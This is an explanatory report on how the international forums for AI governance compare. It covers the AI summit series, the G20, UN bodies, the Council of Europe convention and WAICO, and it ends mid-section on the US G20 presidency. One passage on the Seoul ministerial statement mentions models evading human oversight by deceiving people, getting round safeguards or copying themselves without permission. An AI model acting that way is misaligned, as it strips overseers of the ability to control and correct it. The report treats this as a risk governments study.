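# International AI summits, the G20 and the UN: how the forums for governing AI overlap, diverge and bear on developers

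## What the forums are and what each can decide

International AI governance is governments' joint effort to settle how companies and states should build and use artificial intelligence. No single body is in charge of it. Since November 2023 governments have worked on it through a series of AI summits, the G7, the G20, the United Nations, the Council of Europe and a new organisation that China founded in Shanghai. Most of what these forums produce is not law. They differ in who can block a text and in what happens to a government or company that ignores one. This account is current to 6 December 2026, eight days before the G20's leaders meet in Miami.

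### Summits, presidencies, resolutions and treaties

A summit is a meeting of heads of state or government. Officials negotiate the text in the weeks or months beforehand, and the leaders mostly approve it. The AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, is a loose example. It has no charter and no fixed membership. The host picks the theme, invites the guests and drafts the declaration. Each government then chooses whether to endorse it, and the declaration comes out even if some decline.

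The G20 has a fixed membership of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and it has no headquarters. Each year one member holds the presidency, which means it hosts the meetings, sets the agenda and drafts the texts. The texts need consensus, so they pass only if no member objects. Priorities change with the presidency, which Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held in turn from 2022 to 2025. The United States has it in 2026 and the United Kingdom in 2027. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a Cambridge study of AI policy in forums with mainly non-Western members, included the G20 because the rotation shows what non-Western countries do with an agenda when they control it.

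In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. A majority can pass a resolution, though sponsors usually prefer to have it adopted without a vote. Resolutions make recommendations to governments but do not bind them. The Assembly has more power within the UN, where it can create bodies and assign them work. In August 2025 it set up the UN Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts report evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance open to every member state.

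A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. A government usually signs first, to declare that it intends to join, and then ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament, to agree to be bound. Ratification can follow soon after signing or never happen. China's foreign minister signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the legislature ratified it on 6 November. Many treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they bind any state.

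Soft law consists of declarations, principles and pledges that state what governments or companies should do but, unlike treaties and statutes, are not legally binding. One example is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments published in October 2023. A company cannot be fined or taken to court for breaking it.

Non-binding commitments can still be useful. Legislation takes years, and Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), a survey by a human rights organisation, argued that voluntary codes give companies something practical to follow between the passing of a rule and its enforcement. Governments will also accept a sentence in a declaration that they would refuse in a treaty, though any party can later abandon it.

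### A binding text: the Council of Europe convention

The clearest case of binding law among these forums is the Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence, which is meant to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy described the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, both to members and to non-European countries that had helped draft it.

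In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: the European Union and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, doing so on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention, the leading example of a binding AI treaty, is not yet in force because only the EU has ratified it. Article 30 requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. It would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if all four ratifications arrived before the new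 year, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

The convention's demands on AI companies would be modest in any case. Article 3 obliges each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private firms, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway chose to apply the principles, and the EU declared that it will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

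The exemptions matter more for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On a plain reading, the convention would mostly not apply to a developer that has trained a powerful model and keeps it in-house.

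The treaty also has no international enforcer. Each party must name an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done. The parties meet to exchange information and make recommendations, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party can leave on about three months' notice, and an amendment needs every party's acceptance. The treaty is legally binding, but that doesn't determine how much it requires or who checks compliance. A statute such as the AI Act, which regulators can enforce with fines, can constrain a company much more than this treaty would.

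### Five forums side by side

The table compares the five forums where most AI diplomacy now takes place. WAICO is the newest, and its entries describe plans more than current practice. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing by a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes the structure in the founding agreement. On 9 November 2026, China's foreign ministry said WAICO had 38 founding members and was still in preparation, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

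| Forum | Who belongs | Who sets the agenda | How a text passes | Permanent secretariat | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Whichever governments, companies and experts the host invites | The host, sometimes with a co-host | The host drafts; each government decides whether to endorse | None | Declarations, voluntary company pledges, a scientific report on AI safety |
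| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | The presidency, which changes every year | Consensus; failing that, the presidency can issue a statement in its own name | None | Leaders' declarations, ministers' statements, principles |
| Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states; companies, researchers and civil society can take part | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, in consultation with member states | No vote on a binding text; the co-chairs write a summary | Yes, the UN's own staff | Co-chairs' summaries, discussion of the UN Scientific Panel's reports |
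| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | The presidency, which changes every year | Consensus | None; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, does much of the technical work | Leaders' statements, guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America; open to any state | Its Council | By decision of the Council | Yes, under the founding agreement, in Shanghai | Planned: training and technology for poorer countries, matching of suppliers with users, support for UN work |

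None of the five can pass a rule that a company must obey. WAICO rests on a treaty, but the treaty sets up an organisation, with a council, a staff and a work programme. The forums differ more in whether one government can block a text. It can at the G20 and G7, but at an AI summit it can only decline to sign.

### Regime complex, forum shopping, leverage

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body above them. The G7's code of conduct is an example. According to Global Partners Digital, the G7's ministers had endorsed an OECD report on the risks of generative AI, and the G7 had used a roadmap from the EU-US Trade and Technology Council as a baseline for its own texts. Three institutions therefore shaped this advice to developers, and none of them could overrule the others.

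Where forums overlap, a government can take an issue to whichever one is most likely to give the answer it wants, a practice called forum shopping. For example, a poor country may want help with capacity-building, which means obtaining the computing power, skills and institutions needed to use and govern AI. It has no seat in the G7, but it can raise the matter in the UN, where developing countries hold most of the votes, or in WAICO, which has made capacity-building its first priority.

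Membership in several forums keeps such choices open. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that it signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026. Of the 37 WAICO members that SESEC listed, five also belong to the G20 (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) and none to the G7. Turobov and colleagues found that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, likewise works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no one power dominates.

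Leverage is the ability of a forum, or the governments in it, to make a developer do what it would not otherwise do. The EU has leverage over an American developer that wants European customers because it can fine the company under the AI Act. A summit host that asks the same company to publish its safety tests can use only persuasion and publicity. Leverage usually belongs to particular governments, through their markets and courts, and a forum gains it when those governments agree to use it together.

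### Two meanings of fragmentation

Critics who call AI governance fragmented, as they often do, can mean two things. One is that too many forums deal with the same subject. Global Partners Digital counted more than 50 active international initiatives in October 2023, nearly a quarter of them inside the UN system. Only two of the state-led ones, the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act, aimed at binding rules across borders. The count predates both the Global Dialogue and WAICO. A small foreign ministry or a charity doesn't have the time or staff to follow 50 processes, so it has to guess which of them will matter.

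The other meaning is conflicting rules, where one authority requires something that another forbids or makes pointless. This can happen with only two forums, and it falls hardest on companies that operate in both places. A developer's lawyers may not care how many meetings diplomats attend as long as the resulting rules match, but a diplomat from a small state may care more about the number of meetings, because a dozen forums would be exhausting even if they all repeated one another.

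Turobov and colleagues argue that this variety does little harm. They examined 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024, produced by the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a trade forum of Pacific economies, and found that all four give priority to the same ten themes. They also argue that different rules can do the same job, which they call "functional equivalence". If they do, a single global rulebook is unnecessary. For instance, to limit bias in AI systems, the EU relies on legal duties, while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users.

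The argument is a useful check on the assumption that different approaches must be incompatible, but it rests on official texts. The fact that four forums all write about the digital economy and gender equality shows that they agree on what to discuss, but not that a voluntary standard catches as much bias as a legal duty. One of the study's own examples also looks like a real conflict. APEC promotes the free flow of data across borders, while the African Union asserts sovereignty over data to prevent "digital colonialism". Each policy may suit its members' economies, as the study maintains, but a company that wanted to train a model abroad on African health records could still find that one policy encourages what the other restricts.

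### Timeline, November 2023 to 2027

- **1–2 November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **21 March 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted.
- **17 May 2024:** The Council of Europe adopts its AI convention.
- **21–22 May 2024:** South Korea and the United Kingdom host the second AI summit, in Seoul.
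- **1 July 2024:** The General Assembly adopts a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building.
- **5 September 2024:** The Council of Europe convention opens for signature in Vilnius.
- **22 September 2024:** UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which calls for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France and India co-chair the third AI summit, in Paris.
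- **26 July 2025:** China proposes WAICO, with Shanghai as the tentative seat, as CGTN (2026) reported.
- **26 August 2025:** The General Assembly creates the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- **22–23 November 2025:** G20 leaders meet in Johannesburg.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the fourth AI summit, in New Delhi.
- **15 May 2026:** The European Union ratifies the Council of Europe convention.
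- **July 2026:** The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- **16 July 2026:** 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
- **30–31 July 2026:** Eight more countries sign it.
- **6 November 2026:** China ratifies the WAICO agreement.
- **14–15 December 2026:** G20 leaders meet in Miami.
- **2027:** The United Kingdom holds the G20 presidency.
- **2027:** The Global Dialogue meets for the second time, in New York.
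- **June 2027:** Switzerland hosts the fifth AI summit, in Geneva.

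## The AI summit series, where each host sets the agenda

The AI summits have no charter or secretariat, so each host inherits very little from the last and can choose different themes. The declarations went from warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park in 2023 to omitting the word "risk" entirely in New Delhi in 2026.

### How a summit comes about

Switzerland got the 2027 summit by volunteering for it. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, suggested Geneva to journalists at the Paris summit in February 2025, before the Swiss government had discussed the idea, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. Rösti had 2026 in mind, but India took that year. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council, the country's executive, chose 2027, partly to present Switzerland as a centre of research. After preliminary work with India,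 it confirmed the offer in January 2026 in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. President Guy Parmelin announced there on 19 February that Switzerland would host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported. This suggests that countries volunteer to host and agree the succession with the current host.

The host then gives the meeting a name and a theme. The UK held the AI Safety Summit to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). France held the AI Action Summit, and the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists its objectives as wide access to reliable AI, a lower environmental impact, and effective and inclusive governance. India's AI Impact Summit had three "Sutras" and seven "Chakras",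 or pillars, including skills, science and energy efficiency.

The host also decides who attends each session. China attended Bletchley Park and agreed to the declaration on the first day. On the second day, the UK held a smaller session on testing advanced models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, not including China, along with the EU and a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

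Officials finish most of the drafting before the summit. For Paris, a working group on governance met for seven months with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. EU governments received the final statement three days before the summit opened, and the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) describes it as "to be adopted". India circulated a revised draft at least nine days before its summit. The version in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) differs from the published declaration only in small language corrections and the blank space for endorsers. By the time leaders arrive, a government that dislikes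 the text can realistically only sign it or decline to.

Countries and organisations can still join a summit's declaration after the summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late. The number that had joined the New Delhi Declaration rose from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's official list now has 92.

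The last step is the handover to the next host, which can be as short as one sentence in the declaration. In Seoul, leaders wrote that they looked forward to meeting in France. The Paris statement lists several forthcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference in China, but omits the summit that India was about to host.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

All 28 countries at Bletchley Park and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a text about the most capable general-purpose models published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "issues of control", meaning systems that do not do what people intend. They said companies building such systems have a "particularly strong responsibility"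 for safety, including through testing. The governments set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies to address them.

The Bletchley Park summit's title and headline warning were about safety, but in the declaration the governments also called for help with capacity-building in poorer countries and for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

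South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit six months later, and it produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had met on the second day at Bletchley Park, endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", which gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. They also noted voluntary safety commitments by AI companies.

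Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley text but are missing from this one, which gives no reason for their absence. Mexico and New Zealand are new.

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) goes further into severe risks than any other text in the series. It describes two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

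They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

### Two refusals in Paris

The Paris statement of February 2025 sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better-coordinated international governance. It praises the two earlier summits for their work on safety and notes the voluntary commitments. The only specific risk its signatories promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The statement does not mention thresholds. France was not obliged to take up the Seoul ministers' plan, and the summit series had no staff to follow up on it.

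The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, and their objections differed.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes its objection that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and reports its concern that the text did not deal properly with national security. The American objection was closer to the opposite. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that US officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative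 industry just as it's taking off", and wanted growth to come before safety.

Some observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government would disagree with. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, attributed the refusal partly to a wish to stay aligned with Washington, which Downing Street denied. A year later the UK endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security and contains less on global governance than the Paris text. This suggests that the stated reasons were incomplete, though the government may also have decided that a second refusal was not worth the trouble.

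The two refusals did not stop the statement. At the G20, where texts need consensus, either one would have done so.

### New Delhi and the return of the United States

The fourth summit, in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It drew the longest list of endorsers so far. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) names 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. It does not include Nigeria and Türkiye, which had agreed to the Bletchley text, or South Africa, which had signed in Paris, though their absence does not prove that they refused.

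Such a broad group could agree partly because the declaration requires so little of them. Most of its sections state an aim and then "take note of" or "recognize" something that countries may choose to use. The items include a charter on spreading access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses, a set of tools for trustworthy AI and a playbook on training workers. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and commits nobody to do anything by a given date.

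The declaration also leaves out the language that American officials had reportedly objected to in Paris. It does not use the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "multilateral", but it does include "national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". It is unclear whether India chose this wording to bring the United States back, but it would certainly have made signing easier.

The declaration does not address severe risks. Its closest passage states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but it does not identify those aspects or mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds discussed in Seoul.

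### Did safety give way to investment and development?

Critics of the series often claim that it began with safety and ended with investment and development. The declarations allow a fairly direct test.

| Summit and host's title | Main themes | Endorsers | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023: AI Safety Summit | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | "Catastrophic" harm; cybersecurity, biotechnology, problems of control |
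| Seoul, 2024: AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | In the ministers' text: chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, 2025: AI Action Summit | Access, jobs, sustainability, governance | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; US and UK declined | None |
| New Delhi, 2026: AI Impact Summit | Access to AI resources, growth, skills, science | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None |

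The claim is right about safety. The word "risk", including its plural and compounds, appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, four times in the Seoul leaders' declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't use "safety" either. Word counts are crude, but here they agree with the content. The Seoul ministers were more precise about severe risks than the governments at Bletchley Park had been, and the clear shift away from safety came afterwards, between Seoul and Paris.

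That break seems to have begun before the change of government in Washington in January 2025. The Paris working group had been meeting for seven months before the summit, so France and its partners had started work on a broader agenda while Joe Biden was still president. Vance's speech probably reinforced a move that France had already made.

Development was on the summits' agenda from the beginning and became more prominent as safety became less so. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "investment", and the Paris statement uses it once, in connection with sustainable AI systems. Governments and companies announced the large investment pledges around the meetings, separately from the declarations that governments jointly agreed. Those pledges may well have shaped what leaders and journalists paid attention to.

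Defenders of the change answer that a wider agenda brought in more countries. Three African states agreed to the Bletchley text, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A plausible reason is that governments with no frontier developer on their territory have little to contribute to a discussion of how to test frontier models, but a lot to say about the cost of computing power or whether AI systems work in their citizens' languages.

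The attendance figures don't prove that a wider agenda draws more countries, however, because attendance also depends on the guest list, and the UK chose to invite a small group. The wider agenda's language also seems to be part of why the United States, which has the most important AI companies, didn't sign the Paris declaration. The United States did sign India's declaration, which commits nobody to anything.

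The value of the extra signatures depends on a summit's purpose. If the aim is to spread the benefits of AI, a summit without most of Africa and Asia makes little sense. For severe risks, the number of signatories matters less, because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models. Both governments signed a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023. Together, the later declarations added more than 60 countries but omitted that warning. It isn't obvious that adding countries required the omission, since a host could have kept a paragraph on severe risks in a text about development.

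### What outlasted the meetings

Two pieces of work begun at the early summits have continued, and both have their own staff.

The first is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley Park, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers asked for the final version before the Paris summit. The final version came out in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

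The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence without recommending particular policies, which helps governments with different views support it. Its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't depend on each new host's enthusiasm. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel, with a broader subject and a separate membership.

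The second is a network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and develop better tests. The leaders in Seoul backed cooperation among such bodies in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they had agreed to launch an international network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

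Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

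The new name describes a narrower purpose, which is to improve how governments measure what AI models can do. This was already a large part of the original plan. In Seoul, ministers wanted their institutes to share test data and develop common guidelines for safety testing, and that technical work can continue under either name. But the new name leaves out the reason governments are doing the measuring. An institute can measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon without governments agreeing on what should happen if the result is alarming. The thresholds that ministers proposed in Seoul were meant to supply part of that agreement.

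### Geneva, 21 and 22 June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity "for all", and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings safety back into the official programme, but it refers to the use of AI and may not cover how companies develop it.

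The Federal Council has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of carrying out the plan. Gianotti, a physicist, ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. As the government's delegate, she coordinates the preparations, helps shape the summit's themes and recruits senior participants from governments, science and business. Rösti's ministry leads the work inside the administration, together with the foreign and economic ministries.

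The main event should cost about six million Swiss francs. Outside contributors are funding part of the summit, and the Federal Council has stated that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results. This rule is sensible because the industry under discussion has plenty of money to spend on sponsorship.

At a forum in Bern in September 2026, Rösti said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). The minister saw trust as the state's part of the motto, and acknowledged that no country can answer the open questions about regulation alone. Two months earlier, Rösti had welcomed international governance of AI provided it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global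 over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

Outsiders can influence the agenda of the 2027 Geneva summit in several ways. A consultation on what the summit should achieve drew 55 written submissions, and the consultation's organisers sent the results to a Swiss government forum in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can also take part in a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the summit's two priorities as open enough to take in new developments.

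Switzerland also wants to connect the summit with the work of the United Nations, much of which takes place in Geneva. Rösti announced the summit's dates on 6 July 2026 at the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Switzerland wants to link rule-making more closely with science and practical uses, and to make developing countries' participation a main subject in 2027. The next Global Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so diplomats could take its conclusions to the Geneva summit a month later.

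For now, only timing and Swiss intentions connect the summit to the UN's work on AI. The plans that the Federal Council and the communications office published in August mention neither the Global Dialogue nor the UN Scientific Panel. Including the panel's findings in the summit's programme, or committing to report the summit's results to the UN, might strengthen the link.

Some Swiss politicians want the summit to achieve more. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, called for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks from AI, comparable to the arrangements for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. In *Parldigi direkt* (2026), a column published on 25 November, he also called for independent testing, arguing that developers still largely check their own models. Members of every parliamentary group have submitted a motion calling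 for more ambition and matching funding. The Federal Council hesitated at first but has recommended that parliament accept it.

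## The G20, where every member must agree

Any G20 member can block a text and so can insist on changing sentences it dislikes, which tends to make the G20's texts on AI vague. But when a text passes, the United States and China have both agreed to the same wording.

### How an AI text reaches the leaders

A new presidency starts on 1 December, and the host announces its priorities. Work then proceeds on two tracks, one led by finance ministers and central bank governors and the other by the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas. The sherpa track handles most of the work on AI. Working groups of officials meet during the year and draft language for ministers, who issue their own statements. The sherpas then negotiate the declaration that leaders adopt at the summit, drawing on any language ministers have agreed on.

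The 2026 round followed this pattern. The United States held the first meetings of both tracks in Washington in mid-December 2025, according to NE Global's *Washington takes the reins of the G20 for 2026*. The sherpas met again at the end of June. At a third meeting, around the start of October, they worked on the draft declaration, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026).

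A member can object to a whole statement, a paragraph or a single word. The presidency can then soften the wording, drop the passage, or give up on consensus and publish a chair's statement in its own name. *The G20 under Trump*, a review of the year by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives examples from 2026. Finance ministers ended with a chair's statement that records China's objections to several paragraphs, including those on global economic imbalances. Trade ministers condemned the use of food as a weapon through coercive trade measures but could not agree on forced labour in supply chains. A proposal on excess industrial capacity failed even though the host backed it.

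The host can remove language from a draft more easily than it can add it. Two delegates at the June meeting said the United States "pressed to strip the text of language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender" (Patrick 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources*). Other members can't restore such language over a US objection. They can only refuse something that Washington wants and hope to trade.

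### From the AI Principles to Johannesburg

The G20 first agreed a text on AI in June 2019, under Japan's presidency. Trade and digital ministers attached the G20 AI Principles to the G20's ministerial statement, taking the wording from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted a few weeks earlier. There are five principles for anyone who develops or runs an AI system:

- AI should support inclusive growth and well-being.
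- It should respect human-centred values and fairness.
- People should be able to understand when and how a system affects them.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- Those who develop or operate them should be accountable for how they work.

A second part recommends that governments fund research, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. None of this is binding. The main effect was to extend the OECD's principles to non-member countries, including China, India and Russia. Later presidencies have mostly reaffirmed the principles and added their own concerns.

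India's additions in 2023 favoured growth. Leaders in New Delhi promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI that also considered risks, but the presidency put more effort into digital public infrastructure, such as national identity and payment systems. Brazil's presidency focused on inequality. Under it, G20 digital ministers welcomed guidelines that the group had developed with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for measuring whether people have a usable internet connection.

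South Africa set up a G20 task force on AI in 2025. At the Johannesburg summit that November, G20 leaders welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation with the African Union, and encouraged wider access in Africa to computing power, training and data. They also noted a new UNESCO facility to help countries write AI policies, and recognised the role of the United Nations in international cooperation on AI, "alongside other relevant existing fora".

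The Johannesburg declaration has the G20's longest list of AI safeguards. It includes human rights, transparency, accountability, regulation, safety, "appropriate human oversight" and half a dozen others. Leaders wrote that these "must be addressed" but didn't settle who should address them or how, which probably made it easier to include so many in one sentence.

The United States took no part in that declaration. President Donald Trump boycotted the summit, partly because he dislikes multilateral institutions, according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*. Earlier in the year, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had skipped a foreign ministers' meeting because of South Africa's slogan, "solidarity, equality, sustainability", which he considered a euphemism for diversity programmes and climate policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US government asked at the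 last minute to send a junior diplomat to accept the G20 presidency, and President Cyril Ramaphosa refused.

The other members adopted the text anyway, despite Argentina's reservations (Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues, 2026, *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*). Whether this counts as consensus depends on whether an absent member can object. South Africa got a more ambitious text by going ahead, but the United States had not accepted it and was about to take over the agenda. President Emmanuel Macron warned that the G20 "may be coming to the end of a cycle" (Dawn, 2025, *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*).

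### The American presidency, without South Africa

The United States promised to return the G20 to a "core mission" of economic growth. It set up four working groups, on lighter regulation, affordable energy, technological innovation and trade. The case for cutting the agenda is reasonable. *Globale Ordnungspolitik in der Krise*, Rieck Moncayo and Rischbieter's study for a German political foundation, found that the G20 had taken up almost every field of global policy, often with vague decisions that had no effect. But the Lowy Institute's review found that a shorter agenda did not produce more agreement, because the members still had the same conflicts over trade and industry.

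Trump also announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited, citing its alleged mistreatment of white Afrikaners. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research body, called this an unprecedented breach of protocol, since members should decide on membership by consensus. Western governments wanted to expel Russia in 2022 but could not.

South Africa is therefore still a member by its own account and by the G20's usual practice, but it has not attended this year's meetings. Deutsche Afrika Stiftung's *Press Review CW 51/2025* (2025) reports that South Africa asked other members not to boycott on its behalf and suspended its G20 work until the British presidency. The exclusion also broke up the troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together so that projects continue when the presidency changes.

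In 2024, G20 leaders asked for a review of how the group works, to guide its second cycle of presidencies. South Africa's G20 presidency published the resulting *G20@20 Review Report* on 15 December 2025. The sherpas were due to open the second cycle in Washington that same day, without a South African envoy.

The exclusion removed the government that had run the G20's AI task force a few months earlier. The African Union is still a member and could defend the AI for Africa Initiative, but the main texts that ministers agreed in September 2026 do not mention the initiative or Africa.

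### What Washington wanted at Chapel Hill

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, hosted a meeting of technology and trade ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Stan called this argument procedural because the United States wanted to prevent the creation of institutions that could write rules, rather than propose the rules it preferred.

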